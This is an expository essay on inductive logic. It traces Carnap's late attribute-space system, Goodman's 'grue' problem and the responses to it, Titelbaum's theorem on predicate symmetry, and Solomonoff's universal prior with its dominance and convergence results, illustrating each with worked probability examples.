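Carnap spent his last years on *A Basic System of Inductive Logic*, which his student Richard Jeffrey edited and which appeared posthumously in two parts, in 1971 and 1980. Its main new idea is the attribute space. In a space of colours, for example, each point is an exact shade, similar shades lie close together, and a predicate such as "blue" covers a region. The width of a predicate, γ, is the relative size of its region, and the similarity of two predicates, η, reflects how close their regions are.

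Widths deal with the problem of finer divisions. If the starting probability of red is the share of the space that red covers, splitting blue into light and dark blue leaves red's region, and so the prediction for red, unchanged. Predictions for blue do not change either, because the widths of light and dark blue add up to the width of blue.

Taking account of similarities between properties allows reasoning by analogy. As an illustration (not Carnap's own rule), suppose a ball can be light blue, dark blue or red, each with a starting probability of 1/3. Under the 1952 formula with λ = 3, drawing one light blue ball lowers dark blue and red equally, to 1/4. Now suppose we predict in two steps, first whether the ball is blue and then which blue it is, with λ = 3 for the choice between blue and red and λ = 4 for the choice between the two blues. After one light blue ball, the next is blue with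 probability 3/4, and a blue ball is dark with probability 2/5. Dark blue therefore gets 0.30 and red gets 0.25, so the light blue ball supports dark blue more than it supports red. If the ball drawn had been red, dark blue would have got only 0.25. The probability of dark blue thus depends on which other colours have appeared, which Johnson's condition forbids.

Sznajder (2021), in *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism*, describes the Basic System as an exploration of many possible axioms and parameters. Carnap no longer offered a single family of functions, and he allowed predicates to start with unequal probabilities. Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogical reasoning*, go further and say he had abandoned his long-standing attempt to define inductive reasoning syntactically, by the form of sentences alone. They think his spaces were close to the "conceptual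 spaces" of present-day cognitive science, but that he left them underdeveloped.

Logic supplies very little of what this system needs. It requires coherent probabilities and, Carnap would say, exchangeability. It does not determine which dimensions a space has, how to measure distance in it, how much similarity should count or what λ should be. The choice of distance alone can change a prediction. Suppose three observations have all fallen in the band from 400 to 500 nanometres, which takes up more of the visible spectrum on a scale of frequency than on a scale of wavelength. With λ = 2, the probability that the next observation also falls in the band is about 0.79 if we measure widths by frequency and 0.73 if by wavelength. Experiments on which colours people find similar could favour a particular scale, but the width of "blue" would then depend on facts about human vision.

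### How far symmetry narrows the choice

Perhaps Carnap had too few principles. Since his death, logicians have studied this possibility in a field called pure inductive logic, where they ask which priors satisfy given conditions when the predicates have no particular meaning.

Carnap's symmetry requirements allow many different priors. Suppose that probabilities must stay the same when we swap individuals or swap "black" with "not black". c*, equal weights on state-descriptions, and the average of these two priors all meet both requirements. After three black balls, they give probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, that the next ball is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Haim Gaifman and Jürgen Humburg showed in 1971 that, under exchangeability, seeing a black ball can never lower the probability that the next one is black. Exchangeability doesn't force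 that probability to rise, however, so learning from experience requires a further assumption.

The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, with several collaborators, extended many of Carnap's results to wider classes of priors. They also studied languages with relations, such as "a is heavier than b", and many further kinds of symmetry. The strongest symmetry principle requires a prior to respect every transformation that preserves the logical structure of the language. They showed that for languages with only one-place predicates, the only prior that satisfies this principle is the one with λ = 0, which becomes certain of a law after one instance. Weaker symmetry principles also allow priors that never learn.

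### What failed?

On one account, Carnap began by looking for the one rational confirmation function, failed to find it and gradually became a subjectivist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the early Carnap among those who insisted on a single logical probability measure. His later work can easily be read as a retreat from this position, since he went from one function to a family with one parameter and then to a system with several parameters.

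Sznajder rejects the starting point of this story, writing that critics "mistakenly" took Carnap to have endorsed a single rational function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he always held confirmation to be relative to a linguistic framework, meaning a language together with its rules of inference. If a framework's rules fix the value of P(H | E), a statement of that value is true by those rules. If, after three black balls, a person whose framework has λ = 2 says the probability that the next ball is black is 0.8, and a person whose framework has λ = 10 says it is 0.615, they do not contradict each other, because their statements are about different frameworks.

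Carnap's texts from 1950 mostly support this reading, but not entirely. He said he did not claim that c* was perfectly adequate, "let alone that it is the only adequate one". In the same book, however, he described his task as "narrowing the class of c-functions and finally selecting one of them", so he was still aiming at a single function. By 1952 he was inclined to think there might be no such thing as "the one valid method", though he left the question open.

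The charge of subjectivism fits the later texts badly. In 1963 Carnap denied that anything he had written made his concept of probability subjectivistic. He held that the reasons for accepting the axioms of inductive logic were a priori and came from intuitive judgments about inductive validity. In 1971 he still required every initial credibility function to be exchangeable, which a strict subjectivist would not require of anyone's prior. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, defends Carnap more broadly and concludes that most common criticisms of his inductive logic are spurious and the rest are not fundamental.

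Carnap was consistent, but that doesn't mean he succeeded. If support is relative to a framework, Keynes's verdict that a bizarre reasoner has misjudged the evidence holds only among people who share a framework, and Carnap's reasons for choosing one were partly practical. His appeal to intuition also brings back Ramsey's objection in a milder form. Carnap asked people only to see that certain general axioms are reasonable, not to perceive the degree to which "this is red" supports "that is red". More people agree about exchangeability, one of those axioms, than about any such degree, but exchangeability doesn't determine the degree.

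Someone who adopts λ = 10,000 and then sees a thousand black balls in a row will give the next ball a probability of 6,000/11,000, or about 0.55, of being black. This person has met every condition that defines the 1952 continuum. Carnap could object that they have chosen a poor method, but he would be relying on a view about what the world is like. In an urn where exactly half of the balls are black, their estimates would be almost perfect.

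## Goodman's grue as a test of formal confirmation

Carnap's parameters determine how quickly a reasoner learns from experience, but not which pattern it learns. The same observations usually fit many patterns, and in the 1940s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that theories like Carnap's extend whichever one the language has a basic word for. His best-known example uses two invented colour words, "grue" and "bleen".

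Let t be a future date and suppose, for simplicity, that every emerald is either green or blue. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. It is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

No emerald has to change colour. A grue emerald that is still in the ground at t has been blue all along.

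The definitions also work in reverse, so someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to refer to t to define "green" and "blue". An emerald is green if it is grue and somebody examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. It is blue if it is bleen and somebody examines it before t, or if it is grue and nobody does.

### Nine emeralds in two languages

Suppose people have examined nine emeralds before time t, and all nine are green. We want the probability that a tenth emerald, first examined after t, is green.

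In a language whose only predicate is "green", c* gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 10/11 that the tenth emerald is green. In a language whose only predicate is "grue", the nine emeralds are all grue, so c* gives the same probability that the tenth is grue, which means blue if it is first examined after t. The choice of predicate therefore determines whether the same nine observations favor green or blue by ten to one.

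Carnap's later parameter λ does not remove this disagreement. The probability that the next emerald is green becomes (9 + λ/2)/(9 + λ) in one language, and the probability that it is blue takes the same value in the other. The two languages agree only if λ is infinite, which rules out learning. Hintikka's systems allow laws to have a positive probability, but they give "all emeralds are grue" the same support as "all emeralds are green". If "all", "none" and "some of each" start at 1/3 each, observing nine emeralds raises the probability of the law to 10/11 in either language.

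More evidence increases the disagreement between the two languages here, whereas it reduced the disagreement when we added predicates such as "heavy" to the language of c*. After 999 green emeralds, the probability that the next one is green is 1,000/1,001 in the first language and 1/1,001 in the second.

Exchangeability forbids a prior to single out particular emeralds, but this doesn't favour "green" over "grue", because a prior that treats emeralds alike in one language treats them differently in the other. For example, if somebody examines emeralds a and b before t and c only afterwards, a prior that treats all three alike in terms of "green" treats c differently from a and b in terms of "grue".

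| Colours of a, b and c | The same facts in the other words | Prior probability under c* with "green" | Prior probability under c* with "grue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, green | grue, grue, bleen | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| green, green, blue | grue, grue, grue | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| green, blue, green | grue, bleen, bleen | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Swapping the colours of b and c turns "green, green, blue" into "green, blue, green". The prior based on "green" gives both a probability of 1/12, as exchangeability requires, while the prior based on "grue" gives them 1/4 and 1/12. A speaker of the grue language can object in the same way to the prior based on "green", which gives "grue, grue, bleen" a probability of 1/4 but "grue, bleen, grue" a probability of 1/12.

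If there is no limit to the number of emeralds before or after t, only one prior is exchangeable in both languages. Exchangeability for "green" requires green emeralds to have the same long-run share, r, before and after t. Exchangeability for "grue" requires the same of grue emeralds. The grue emeralds are the green ones before t and the blue ones after it, so the share of blue emeralds after t must also be r. Then r = 1 − r, and r is 1/2. Under this prior, the color of each emerald is like the toss of a fair coin, so observing some emeralds never changes the probability that the next one is green.

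A defender of c* could reply that we know when each emerald was examined, but neither language can express it. Carnap did require reasoners to use all their relevant evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If we add the predicate "examined before t", both languages divide emeralds into the same four basic kinds, and c* gives the same answer in both. But the first nine emeralds were examined before t and the tenth was not, so none of the nine belongs to either kind that the tenth could be. c* therefore gives a probability of 1/2 that the tenth is green, and would do so even if a million green emeralds had been examined before t.

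### The exchange between Goodman and Carnap

Goodman (1946) first presented the problem in *A Query on Confirmation*, using an example about marbles. Someone has drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE day, and every one was red. Let "S" apply to marbles that are red and drawn by VE day, and to marbles that are not red and drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are S, so formally they support "the next marble is S" just as well as "the next marble is red". The definition does not need a date, because "S" could instead mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100".

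Carnap required basic predicates to be independent, which keeps "red" and "S" out of the same language and so prevents contradictory predictions within a language. Goodman thought this helped little, because a language with only "S" is as admissible as one with only "red". Carnap's concept of width does not distinguish the two predicates either, because all basic predicates have the same width.

The choice of individuals can matter as much as the choice of predicates. The same paper includes an example by the philosopher Carl Hempel in which a machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 balls, we want the probability that the next three will be not red, not red and red. If each ball counts as an individual, c* gives 65/98 × 66/99 × 33/100, or about 0.15. If each group of three counts as an individual and the only predicate is "not red, not red, red", all 32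 groups have satisfied it, and c* gives 33/34, or about 0.97.

Grouping the balls works well here, but not in general. Suppose the colours of the first 96 balls follow no pattern. We could count them as one individual and invent a predicate for their exact sequence. The prediction that the next 96 balls will repeat the sequence is then confirmed to degree 1 under the theory of Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which Goodman used for his calculations. Under c* the degree is 2/3, which is hardly more sensible. At the other extreme, if we record everything about each toss, including its unique date, nothing we have observed can happen again.

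Goodman concluded that Carnap, Hempel and others had built a valuable mathematical apparatus that people could use once they knew which predicates are projectible. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predicting that it will apply to new cases.

Carnap answered in 1947 by dividing properties into three classes. Purely qualitative properties, such as being red, can be defined without mentioning any particular individual, place or time. Purely positional properties, such as being drawn by VE day, concern only place or time. Mixed properties, such as "S", combine the two. Carnap required the basic predicates of his languages to stand for simple, purely qualitative properties. This rule excludes "S" and would also exclude "grue".

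Goodman replied that what counts as purely qualitative depends on which predicates we start with. We need a date to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue", but we also need one to define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". Carnap's short 1948 reply did not settle the matter.

In *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, MacBride (2021) argues that Carnap's answer to grue relied on a metaphysics of simple properties, even though Carnap is famous for rejecting metaphysics. This reliance is a problem for logical probability because no truth of logic makes green simple and grue complex.

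People can see that an emerald is green just by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue they also need to know the date. This difference exists only because of how human eyes and brains work. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, draws a comparison with the word "odourless", which must have seemed a natural predicate for most of history, although the chemicals that people can smell have almost no underlying scientific unity.

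We can't dismiss "grue" for mentioning a time, either. Titelbaum points out that "at home" applied to three different places in succession while he was a graduate student, yet anyone could safely have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. In Aristotelian physics, lifeless objects naturally moved in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws hold everywhere, so it is an empirical finding that place doesn't matter to physical kinds.

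### Entrenchment and natural properties

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people have used the words. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate true of the same things, to project from observed cases to new ones. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should prefer the one whose predicates are much better entrenched. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", so we should expect the next emerald to be green.

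This rule describes scientific and everyday practice fairly well, but it makes the right prediction depend on a community's past. If people had always spoken of grue and bleen, it would lead them to expect blue emeralds after t. The past success of "green" doesn't favor it over "grue", because until t every correct prediction that an emerald would be green is also a correct prediction that it would be grue.

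Entrenchment is also a poor guide to new scientific terms. When Antoine Lavoisier introduced "oxygen" in the late eighteenth century, chemists had been using "phlogiston" for much longer. As Titelbaum says, that longer use did not help a chemist decide which term belonged in the laws of nature.

Goodman (1984) still held that a valid inductive inference requires "right categorization" in addition to certain formal relations among sentences, and that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false. He did not think the choice of categories needed any basis deeper than practice.

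The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more naturalistic answer in 1969. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection has favoured those whose sense led to successful predictions. This may explain why we project "green". But if t is still in the future, ancestors who projected "grue" would have survived just as well, so natural selection gives no independent reason to expect that "green" will go on succeeding.

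David Lewis placed the difference between green and grue in the world itself. According to MacBride, Goodman at first persuaded Lewis that all properties are equal, but by the early 1980s Lewis had come to distinguish natural properties from "gruesome" ones. Things that share natural properties objectively resemble each other, and natural properties give things their causal powers. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the perfectly natural ones, so grue is less natural than green.

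Lewis used this distinction to explain how we interpret other people. Someone who expects unexamined emeralds to be grue, for no special reason, is unreasonable in a strong sense, and we avoid attributing such beliefs to people if another interpretation fits their behaviour equally well. MacBride calls this a response to Goodman, but Titelbaum notes that Lewis never claimed natural properties would solve the problem of projection.

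Even if Lewis was right that some properties are natural, a reasoner still has to find out which ones they are. Titelbaum imagines a reasoner, Pedro, who wants to learn the list of natural properties from his evidence. No observation implies that green is on the list and grue is not, so Pedro has to judge which list the evidence favours. But what the evidence favours depends on which properties are natural, so he already needs the list to make that judgement.

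Perhaps Pedro could start with a rough list and rough judgments about evidence, and adjust each to fit the other. If the result depends on where he starts, two people with the same evidence can end up with different lists. If he would reach the same result from any starting point, including one with "grue" in place of "green", then the procedure itself must favour some properties over others, and we would need a reason to trust it.

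In his posthumously published work, Carnap treated grue as a problem about choosing a framework. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished "descriptional" predicates such as "green" from "descriptional-locational" ones such as "grue", and assigned the choice between languages to applied inductive logic. This fits the rest of his philosophy better than his 1947 answer did, but it concedes Goodman's main point. Someone who chooses the grue language breaks no rule of inductive logic, and before t there is no practical reason to prefer the green language, because both have been equally successful.

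### Titelbaum's theorem

Philosophers still disagree about how much grue damages particular theories of confirmation. Boyce argues in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes* that it threatens Hempel's theory no more than Hempel's own paradox of the ravens does, in which a white shoe counts as evidence that all ravens are black. Goodman had claimed more broadly that if a definition of confirmation has no criterion for which hypotheses are lawlike, any evidence will confirm any prediction. He gave only examples, but Becker (1977) supplied a general argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, and Titelbaum later proved a result that does not depend on any particular definition of confirmation.

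Titelbaum considers an objective relation that holds when evidence e favours one hypothesis, h₁, over another, h₂. He assumes very little about it. It need not come in degrees, and it need not rank every pair of hypotheses. It must only be one-way, so that if e favours h₁ over h₂, it does not also favour h₂ over h₁. He then proves that no such relation can satisfy both of the following conditions:

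- **Substantivity.** Evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another even though all three are logically independent. For example, our evidence favours the sun's coming over the horizon tomorrow over a giant Cadillac's doing so, although it implies neither.
- **Identical treatment of predicates.** Suppose that swapping predicates turns h₁ into h₂ and h₂ into h₁, but leaves e equivalent to what it was. Then e favours neither hypothesis.

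The swap has to work in an adequate language, one that can express whatever structure in the evidence and hypotheses matters to the relation, and whose basic sentences are independent of each other. One such language is enough, because the relation holds between propositions, not sentences.

We can illustrate the idea with "green" and "grue" as the two basic predicates of one language. They are independent, since an emerald can be both, neither, or just one of the two. We can define "examined before t" as "green and grue, or neither". The evidence is that nine emeralds are both green and grue, and the hypotheses are that the tenth is green and that the tenth is grue. If we swap the two predicates, the evidence stays the same and the hypotheses change places. A relation that treats predicates alike cannot favour either hypothesis. (In this language, c* gives each of them a probability of 11/13.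 If we then learn that nobody examined the tenth emerald before t, exactly one of them is true, and each has a probability of 1/2.)

Titelbaum shows how to construct such a language for any logically independent evidence and hypotheses. He first counts the state-descriptions in which only one of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose h₂ alone is true in four and h₁ alone in two. He splits one of the two into three by using further independent properties, such as whether a certain digit of an object's mass is 3, so that each hypothesis alone is true in four. He matches the numbers separately for the cases where e is true and the cases where it is false. He then pairs each state-description in which h₁ alone is true with one in which h₂ alone is true, and redescribes them with new predicates F and G. One member of each pair is F and not G, the other is G and not F, and the two agree on every other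 predicate. Swapping F and G therefore exchanges h₁ and h₂, and he arranges the remaining cases so that the swap leaves e unchanged.

The new predicates may be much stranger than "grue", but a theory that treats all predicates alike gives no grounds for excluding them. The construction uses only finite languages, so it doesn't depend on the puzzles about infinite sets that arise for the principle of indifference.

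The values of c* are relative to a language, so the theorem does not refute it. But the theorem shows that no better formula of the same kind can remove this relativity. A formal theory that treats predicates alike can yield interesting conclusions only if they change with the language. Evidence can rule out possible worlds, but it can rank the ones that remain only if they already have a ranking from another source. In a Bayesian theory, the prior provides that ranking.

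One of the three responses Titelbaum describes is to claim that we can know a priori which properties are special. A defender of logical probability needs this response, because it is the only one that keeps the support relation both objective and knowable. Titelbaum argues that it requires an implausibly strong view of what people can know without evidence, though he doesn't claim to refute this response. Theories of what makes a property special, such as Lewis's, have treated the list of special properties as an empirical matter.

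Another response, which Titelbaum calls hard externalism, is to accept that an objective relation exists but deny that people can tell when it holds. He objects that the followers of Copernicus could tell that the astronomical evidence favoured their theory, even though they were wrong about many of the basic categories of astronomy. He also imagines Roxy, a chemist whose evidence favours neither the oxygen theory nor the phlogiston theory. If oxygen is a natural kind, the hard externalist has to say that Roxy is justified in predicting that each experiment will turn out as the oxygen theory implies, and that she could then conclude that the theory is true without running any of them.

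Titelbaum prefers subjectivism, the view that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to some feature of the reasoner, such as a language, a list of properties or a prior. Subjective Bayesians already accept this, along with the kind of disagreement Anna and Ben had about the coin.

Titelbaum thinks the best objection to his proof is that its languages are too simple. They have no quantifiers and no way to express that one property resembles another, whereas our evidence may include that two shades look alike. Carnap's attribute spaces contain this kind of information. Titelbaum replies that anyone who relies on the objection must accept that simple evidence never favours one simple hypothesis over another. He also acknowledges that he has not extended the proof to richer languages. An objective relation could therefore still exist, but its defenders would have to explain why a space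 that puts green emeralds close together is better than one that does the same for grue emeralds.

### What a successor theory has to provide

One way to pass Goodman's test is to give a reason for privileging some predicates over others that does not rely on evidence we can interpret only with those predicates. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it requires a measure of length that does not depend on the language, because "grue" needs a long definition in English and "green" needs one in the grue language.

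The alternative is to accept that the probabilities are relative to a language and show that this does little harm. But before t, more evidence only makes the grue reasoner more confident of the wrong answer, although subjectivists usually say that evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. Someone who uses c* with "grue" and has seen nine green emeralds before t must see ten more after t before green becomes more probable than blue. Someone who has seen 999 before t must see 1,000 more. However much evidence we have collected, there is a version of "grue" with a later date.

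A reasoner can limit the damage by giving some weight to both languages. Suppose each starts with a weight of 1/2. The nine emeralds are equally probable in both, so the weights do not change, and the tenth emerald is green with probability 1/2. If it is green, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the green language, and the probability that the next emerald is green rises to about 0.85. If the grue language had started with a weight of only 1/100, the probability that the tenth emerald is green would have been about 0.90.

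Using a mixture of languages is an improvement, but it depends on the starting weights. There is a different grue language for every possible date, and infinitely many languages cannot all have the same positive weight, so any mixture must give some of them more weight than others from the start. Solomonoff's universal prior assigns weights according to the lengths of computer programs, and a programming language can have a short instruction for "grue" just as English has a short word for "green".

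## Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied the logical basis of probability with Carnap while majoring in physics at the University of Chicago. An archive in Pittsburgh holds four pages of Carnap's notes from March 1951 headed "R.J. Solomonoff". According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, and wrote a memo on inductive inference there. He later called his method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap" (Solomonoff, in *Notes on Scientific Method*).

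*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes in detail what Solomonoff took from Carnap. Solomonoff wanted a value for c(a, T), the degree to which a long sequence of symbols T confirms the prediction that the symbol a comes next. Like Carnap, he treated such predictions as the basic form of induction, required the sequence to contain all the relevant evidence, and thought that predictions did not require laws.

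Solomonoff rejected Carnap's way of assigning the prior. Looking back in 1997, he objected that it depended heavily on the language, and that the evidence counted for less as the language became more complete. Carnap's function c* behaves this way when we add predicates to its language.

In 1964 Solomonoff replaced the sentences of a language with programs for a universal computer. A regularity, which for Carnap's functions had to be expressible in the basic predicates, became anything that lets a short program print the data. The order of the observations now matters, so he gave up exchangeability. For example, a short program can print an endless alternation of black and non-black, a pattern that c* cannot learn to predict.

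Solomonoff believed he had overcome the dependence on language. Sterkenburg calls this overly optimistic, because the data must already come as a string of separate symbols. Before a computer can predict the colours of emeralds, somebody has to decide that 0 stands for "green" and not "grue".

### Random programs

Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed four models of prediction but proved little about them. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970. His version uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads input and prints output one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has printed.

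Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose each input bit. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. We can see how this works on a very small machine:

| Input begins with | What the machine prints | Probability of this beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a copy of the remaining input | 1/2 |
| 10 | zeros forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | ones forever | 1/8 |
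| 111 | nothing | 1/8 |

Two inputs are just long enough to make the output begin with 000. One is 0000, which copies three zeros and has probability 1/16. The other is 10, with probability 1/4. Adding these probabilities gives M(000) = 5/16.

In general, a program is minimal for x if it makes the output begin with x and would no longer do so if we removed bits from its end. A program p of length ℓ(p) has probability 2^−ℓ(p). No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so we can add up their probabilities:

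M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p for x.

The probability that 0 follows x is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 is x with a 0 added at the end. On the small machine M(0000) = 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32, so the probability of another 0 is 9/10 after three zeros. After ten zeros, the probability is 1,025/1,026. c* gives another black ball a probability of 4/5 after three black balls and 11/12 after ten.

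The small machine can print 010101… only by copying it. Solomonoff's prior requires a universal monotone machine, which can simulate any other monotone machine after reading a code for that machine.

These values need not add up like ordinary probabilities. On the small machine, M(0) = 1/2 and M(1) = 3/8, which add up to 7/8. The missing 1/8 is the probability of inputs that begin with 111, for which the machine prints nothing. M is therefore a semimeasure, which means that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Solomonoff also described how to rescale the values so that they add up properly, and other writers interpret the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device that makes a universal prior possible.

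*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the same sum from the principle of indifference. The derivation gives every input of some fixed length the same probability and counts those that make the machine print x. Of the 16 four-bit inputs to the small machine, five make it print 000 (0000 and the four that begin with 10), so the share is again 5/16. Unlike indifference between output strings, which Keynes's urn showed to rule out learning, indifference between programs does not rule it out, because many different inputs lead to the same orderly output.

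### The same prior as a mixture

The input to a universal machine starts with a code for some other machine, and the remaining random bits then serve as that machine's input. If the code for machine i is seven bits long, the coin tosses produce it with probability 2⁻⁷. We can therefore also write the prior as a weighted average,

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints a string beginning with x when it runs on random bits, and wᵢ is the weight that comes from its code.

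Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about the source of the data. One hypothesis is that every symbol is the toss of a fair coin, another is that 30% of the symbols are ones in the long run, and another is that the data are the binary digits of π. The list also includes the function c*, treated as a rule for assigning probabilities to strings of zeros and ones. It contains exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that never decrease, even though we may never know how close they are.

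Solomonoff had also considered a mixture of computable probability measures only. But no program can list exactly those measures, though a program can list all monotone machines. Levin's wider class also includes the mixture itself. The predictions are still not computable, which is the subject of Putnam's objection.

The two definitions yield the same priors, by a theorem that Sterkenburg credits to Wood, Sunehag and Hutter and to his own earlier work. Every prior defined by a universal monotone machine is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with positive computable weights, and every such mixture comes from some universal machine. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing each hypothesis's initial weight.

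### A long run of zeros

Suppose that a universal machine has a 20-bit program that prints zeros forever. This program alone contributes 2⁻²⁰ to the probability of any run of zeros, however long. The value of M for a run of n zeros falls as n grows, but never below 2⁻²⁰, so the ratio of each value to the one before it must approach 1. This ratio is the probability that another zero will follow.

Over the whole infinite run, the probabilities M gives to anything other than another zero also have a finite sum. If p is the probability given to the symbol that actually comes next, then 1 − p is never more than −ln p, so the sum is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. Under c* the corresponding probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite sum. This is why an endless run has probability zero under c* but not under M.

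As a run of identical symbols grows, the probability M gives to a different symbol coming next falls unevenly. Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that after n identical symbols this probability is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. K(n) appears because a program that prints n zeros and then a one has to specify n. For most n the probability is at most about 1/n, but it is higher for numbers with short descriptions. After 2²⁰ (1,048,576) zeros, for example, M gives more probability to a one than it does after a typical seven-digit number of zeros.

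Hutter admits that this looks odd. He argues that special dates sometimes matter, as when people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. He adds that we seldom know exactly how many sunrises or ravens people have observed, and that averaging over the possible numbers smooths out the peaks.

### What the theorems guarantee

The central property of M is dominance. For every hypothesis ν on the list, with weight w,

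M(x) ≥ w × ν(x) for every string x.

The proof takes one step: M(x) is a sum that includes w × ν(x), and none of the other terms is negative.

Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than any of its hypotheses. The usual measure is logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ p when the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that came next. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a prediction of 1/4 has a loss of two. The total loss of M over a string x is −log₂ M(x). By dominance, this exceeds the loss of ν by at most −log₂ w for every string, whatever produced it. If w is 2⁻²⁰, the total loss of M is never more than 20 bits above that of ν, even after a trillion predictions.

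Since Carnap's function c* is among the hypotheses, M's loss can exceed that of c* by at most a fixed number of bits, and it can be far lower. On 1,000 strictly alternating symbols, c* loses about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol. M's loss on the same string is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the alternation.

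A convergence theorem also shows that if a computable probability measure μ generates the data, the predictions of M approach those of μ with probability 1 under μ. Hutter proves that the expected sum of the squared distances between the two sets of predictions is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the complexity of μ. The expected total error is therefore small when the source is simple.

A limit on the total number of errors gives no assurance about the next prediction, because the errors could occur at any time. The limit can also be far too high. Hutter considers a series of identical pictures, each of which takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total errors allows on the order of a million. A different limit, which counts only what the first picture leaves unknown about the source, shows that few errors remain after that picture.

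The convergence theorem assumes a computable source, though M can also predict some uncomputable sources well. For example, M learns to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias no program can compute, because c* does and M never falls far behind c*. Hutter thinks it is safe to assume a computable source, since a physical system that no computer could simulate would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever is effectively computable. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about nature, and hard to evaluate.

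The invariance theorem concerns the choice of machine. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

To run V's programs on U, we put an interpreter for V in front of them, and c is the length of the interpreter. Solomonoff indicated this result in 1964, and Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed similar ideas in the same decade. A corresponding bound holds for priors. If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, U's prior gives every string at least 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ times the probability V's prior gives it. This factor is the same for all strings, but it may be extremely small.

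### The convergence reply

People who use different machines start from different priors, much as Anna and Ben did with their coin. The standard reply is that their predictions will eventually agree.

It rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose that P and Q are probability measures, and that P gives probability zero to every event that Q gives probability zero. Then, with probability 1 according to P, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates.

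Universal priors meet this condition automatically. Each is a mixture of all the hypotheses on the list and is also on the list, so any two universal priors are part of each other's mixtures. Each therefore gives probability 1 to eventual agreement with the other, provided that the missing probability counts as the probability that the sequence ends. If a computable source generates the data, both also approach the true probabilities.

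Subjective Bayesians appeal to the same theorem, but they have to assume that people's priors agree about what is possible, whereas Solomonoff's construction guarantees this agreement. It still gives no date by which the predictions will be close, and convergence "with probability 1" allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

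### The case for the universal prior

Hutter argues that Solomonoff's prior solves several problems that earlier priors could not, the first being the confirmation of laws. Under c*, a law about infinitely many ravens has probability zero. Hutter first repairs this as Hintikka did, by giving the hypothesis that exactly 100% of ravens are black a positive probability of its own. But other shares need the same treatment, such as 1/2 for testing whether a coin is fair and 1/6 for a die. Hutter therefore gives every share that a program can compute a positive probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Program length thus replaces Hintikka's free parameter in setting these probabilities.

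Every computable law also has a positive starting weight, so evidence can raise its probability, but a single favourable instance may not. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) examines the law that all ravens are black, whose prior is the total weight of the programs that never print a non-black raven. Under Nicod's criterion, observing a black raven should always support the law. With Solomonoff's prior, the observation sometimes lowers the law's probability because it also eliminates programs that fit the law but predicted a different observation.

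Hutter next addresses the problem that the probability of the ball in the box being red depended on how we divided up the possibilities. Among the standard priors that treat all categories alike, only the overconfident straight rule gives the same predictions however we group the categories. Hutter proves that the universal prior changes by no more than a constant factor under simple computable regroupings. This is an advantage over Carnap's early systems when there is a lot of data. With little data, a constant factor can determine the prediction, and Hutter lists the unknown constants, the dependence on the choice of machine and the prediction of short sequences among the theory's problems.

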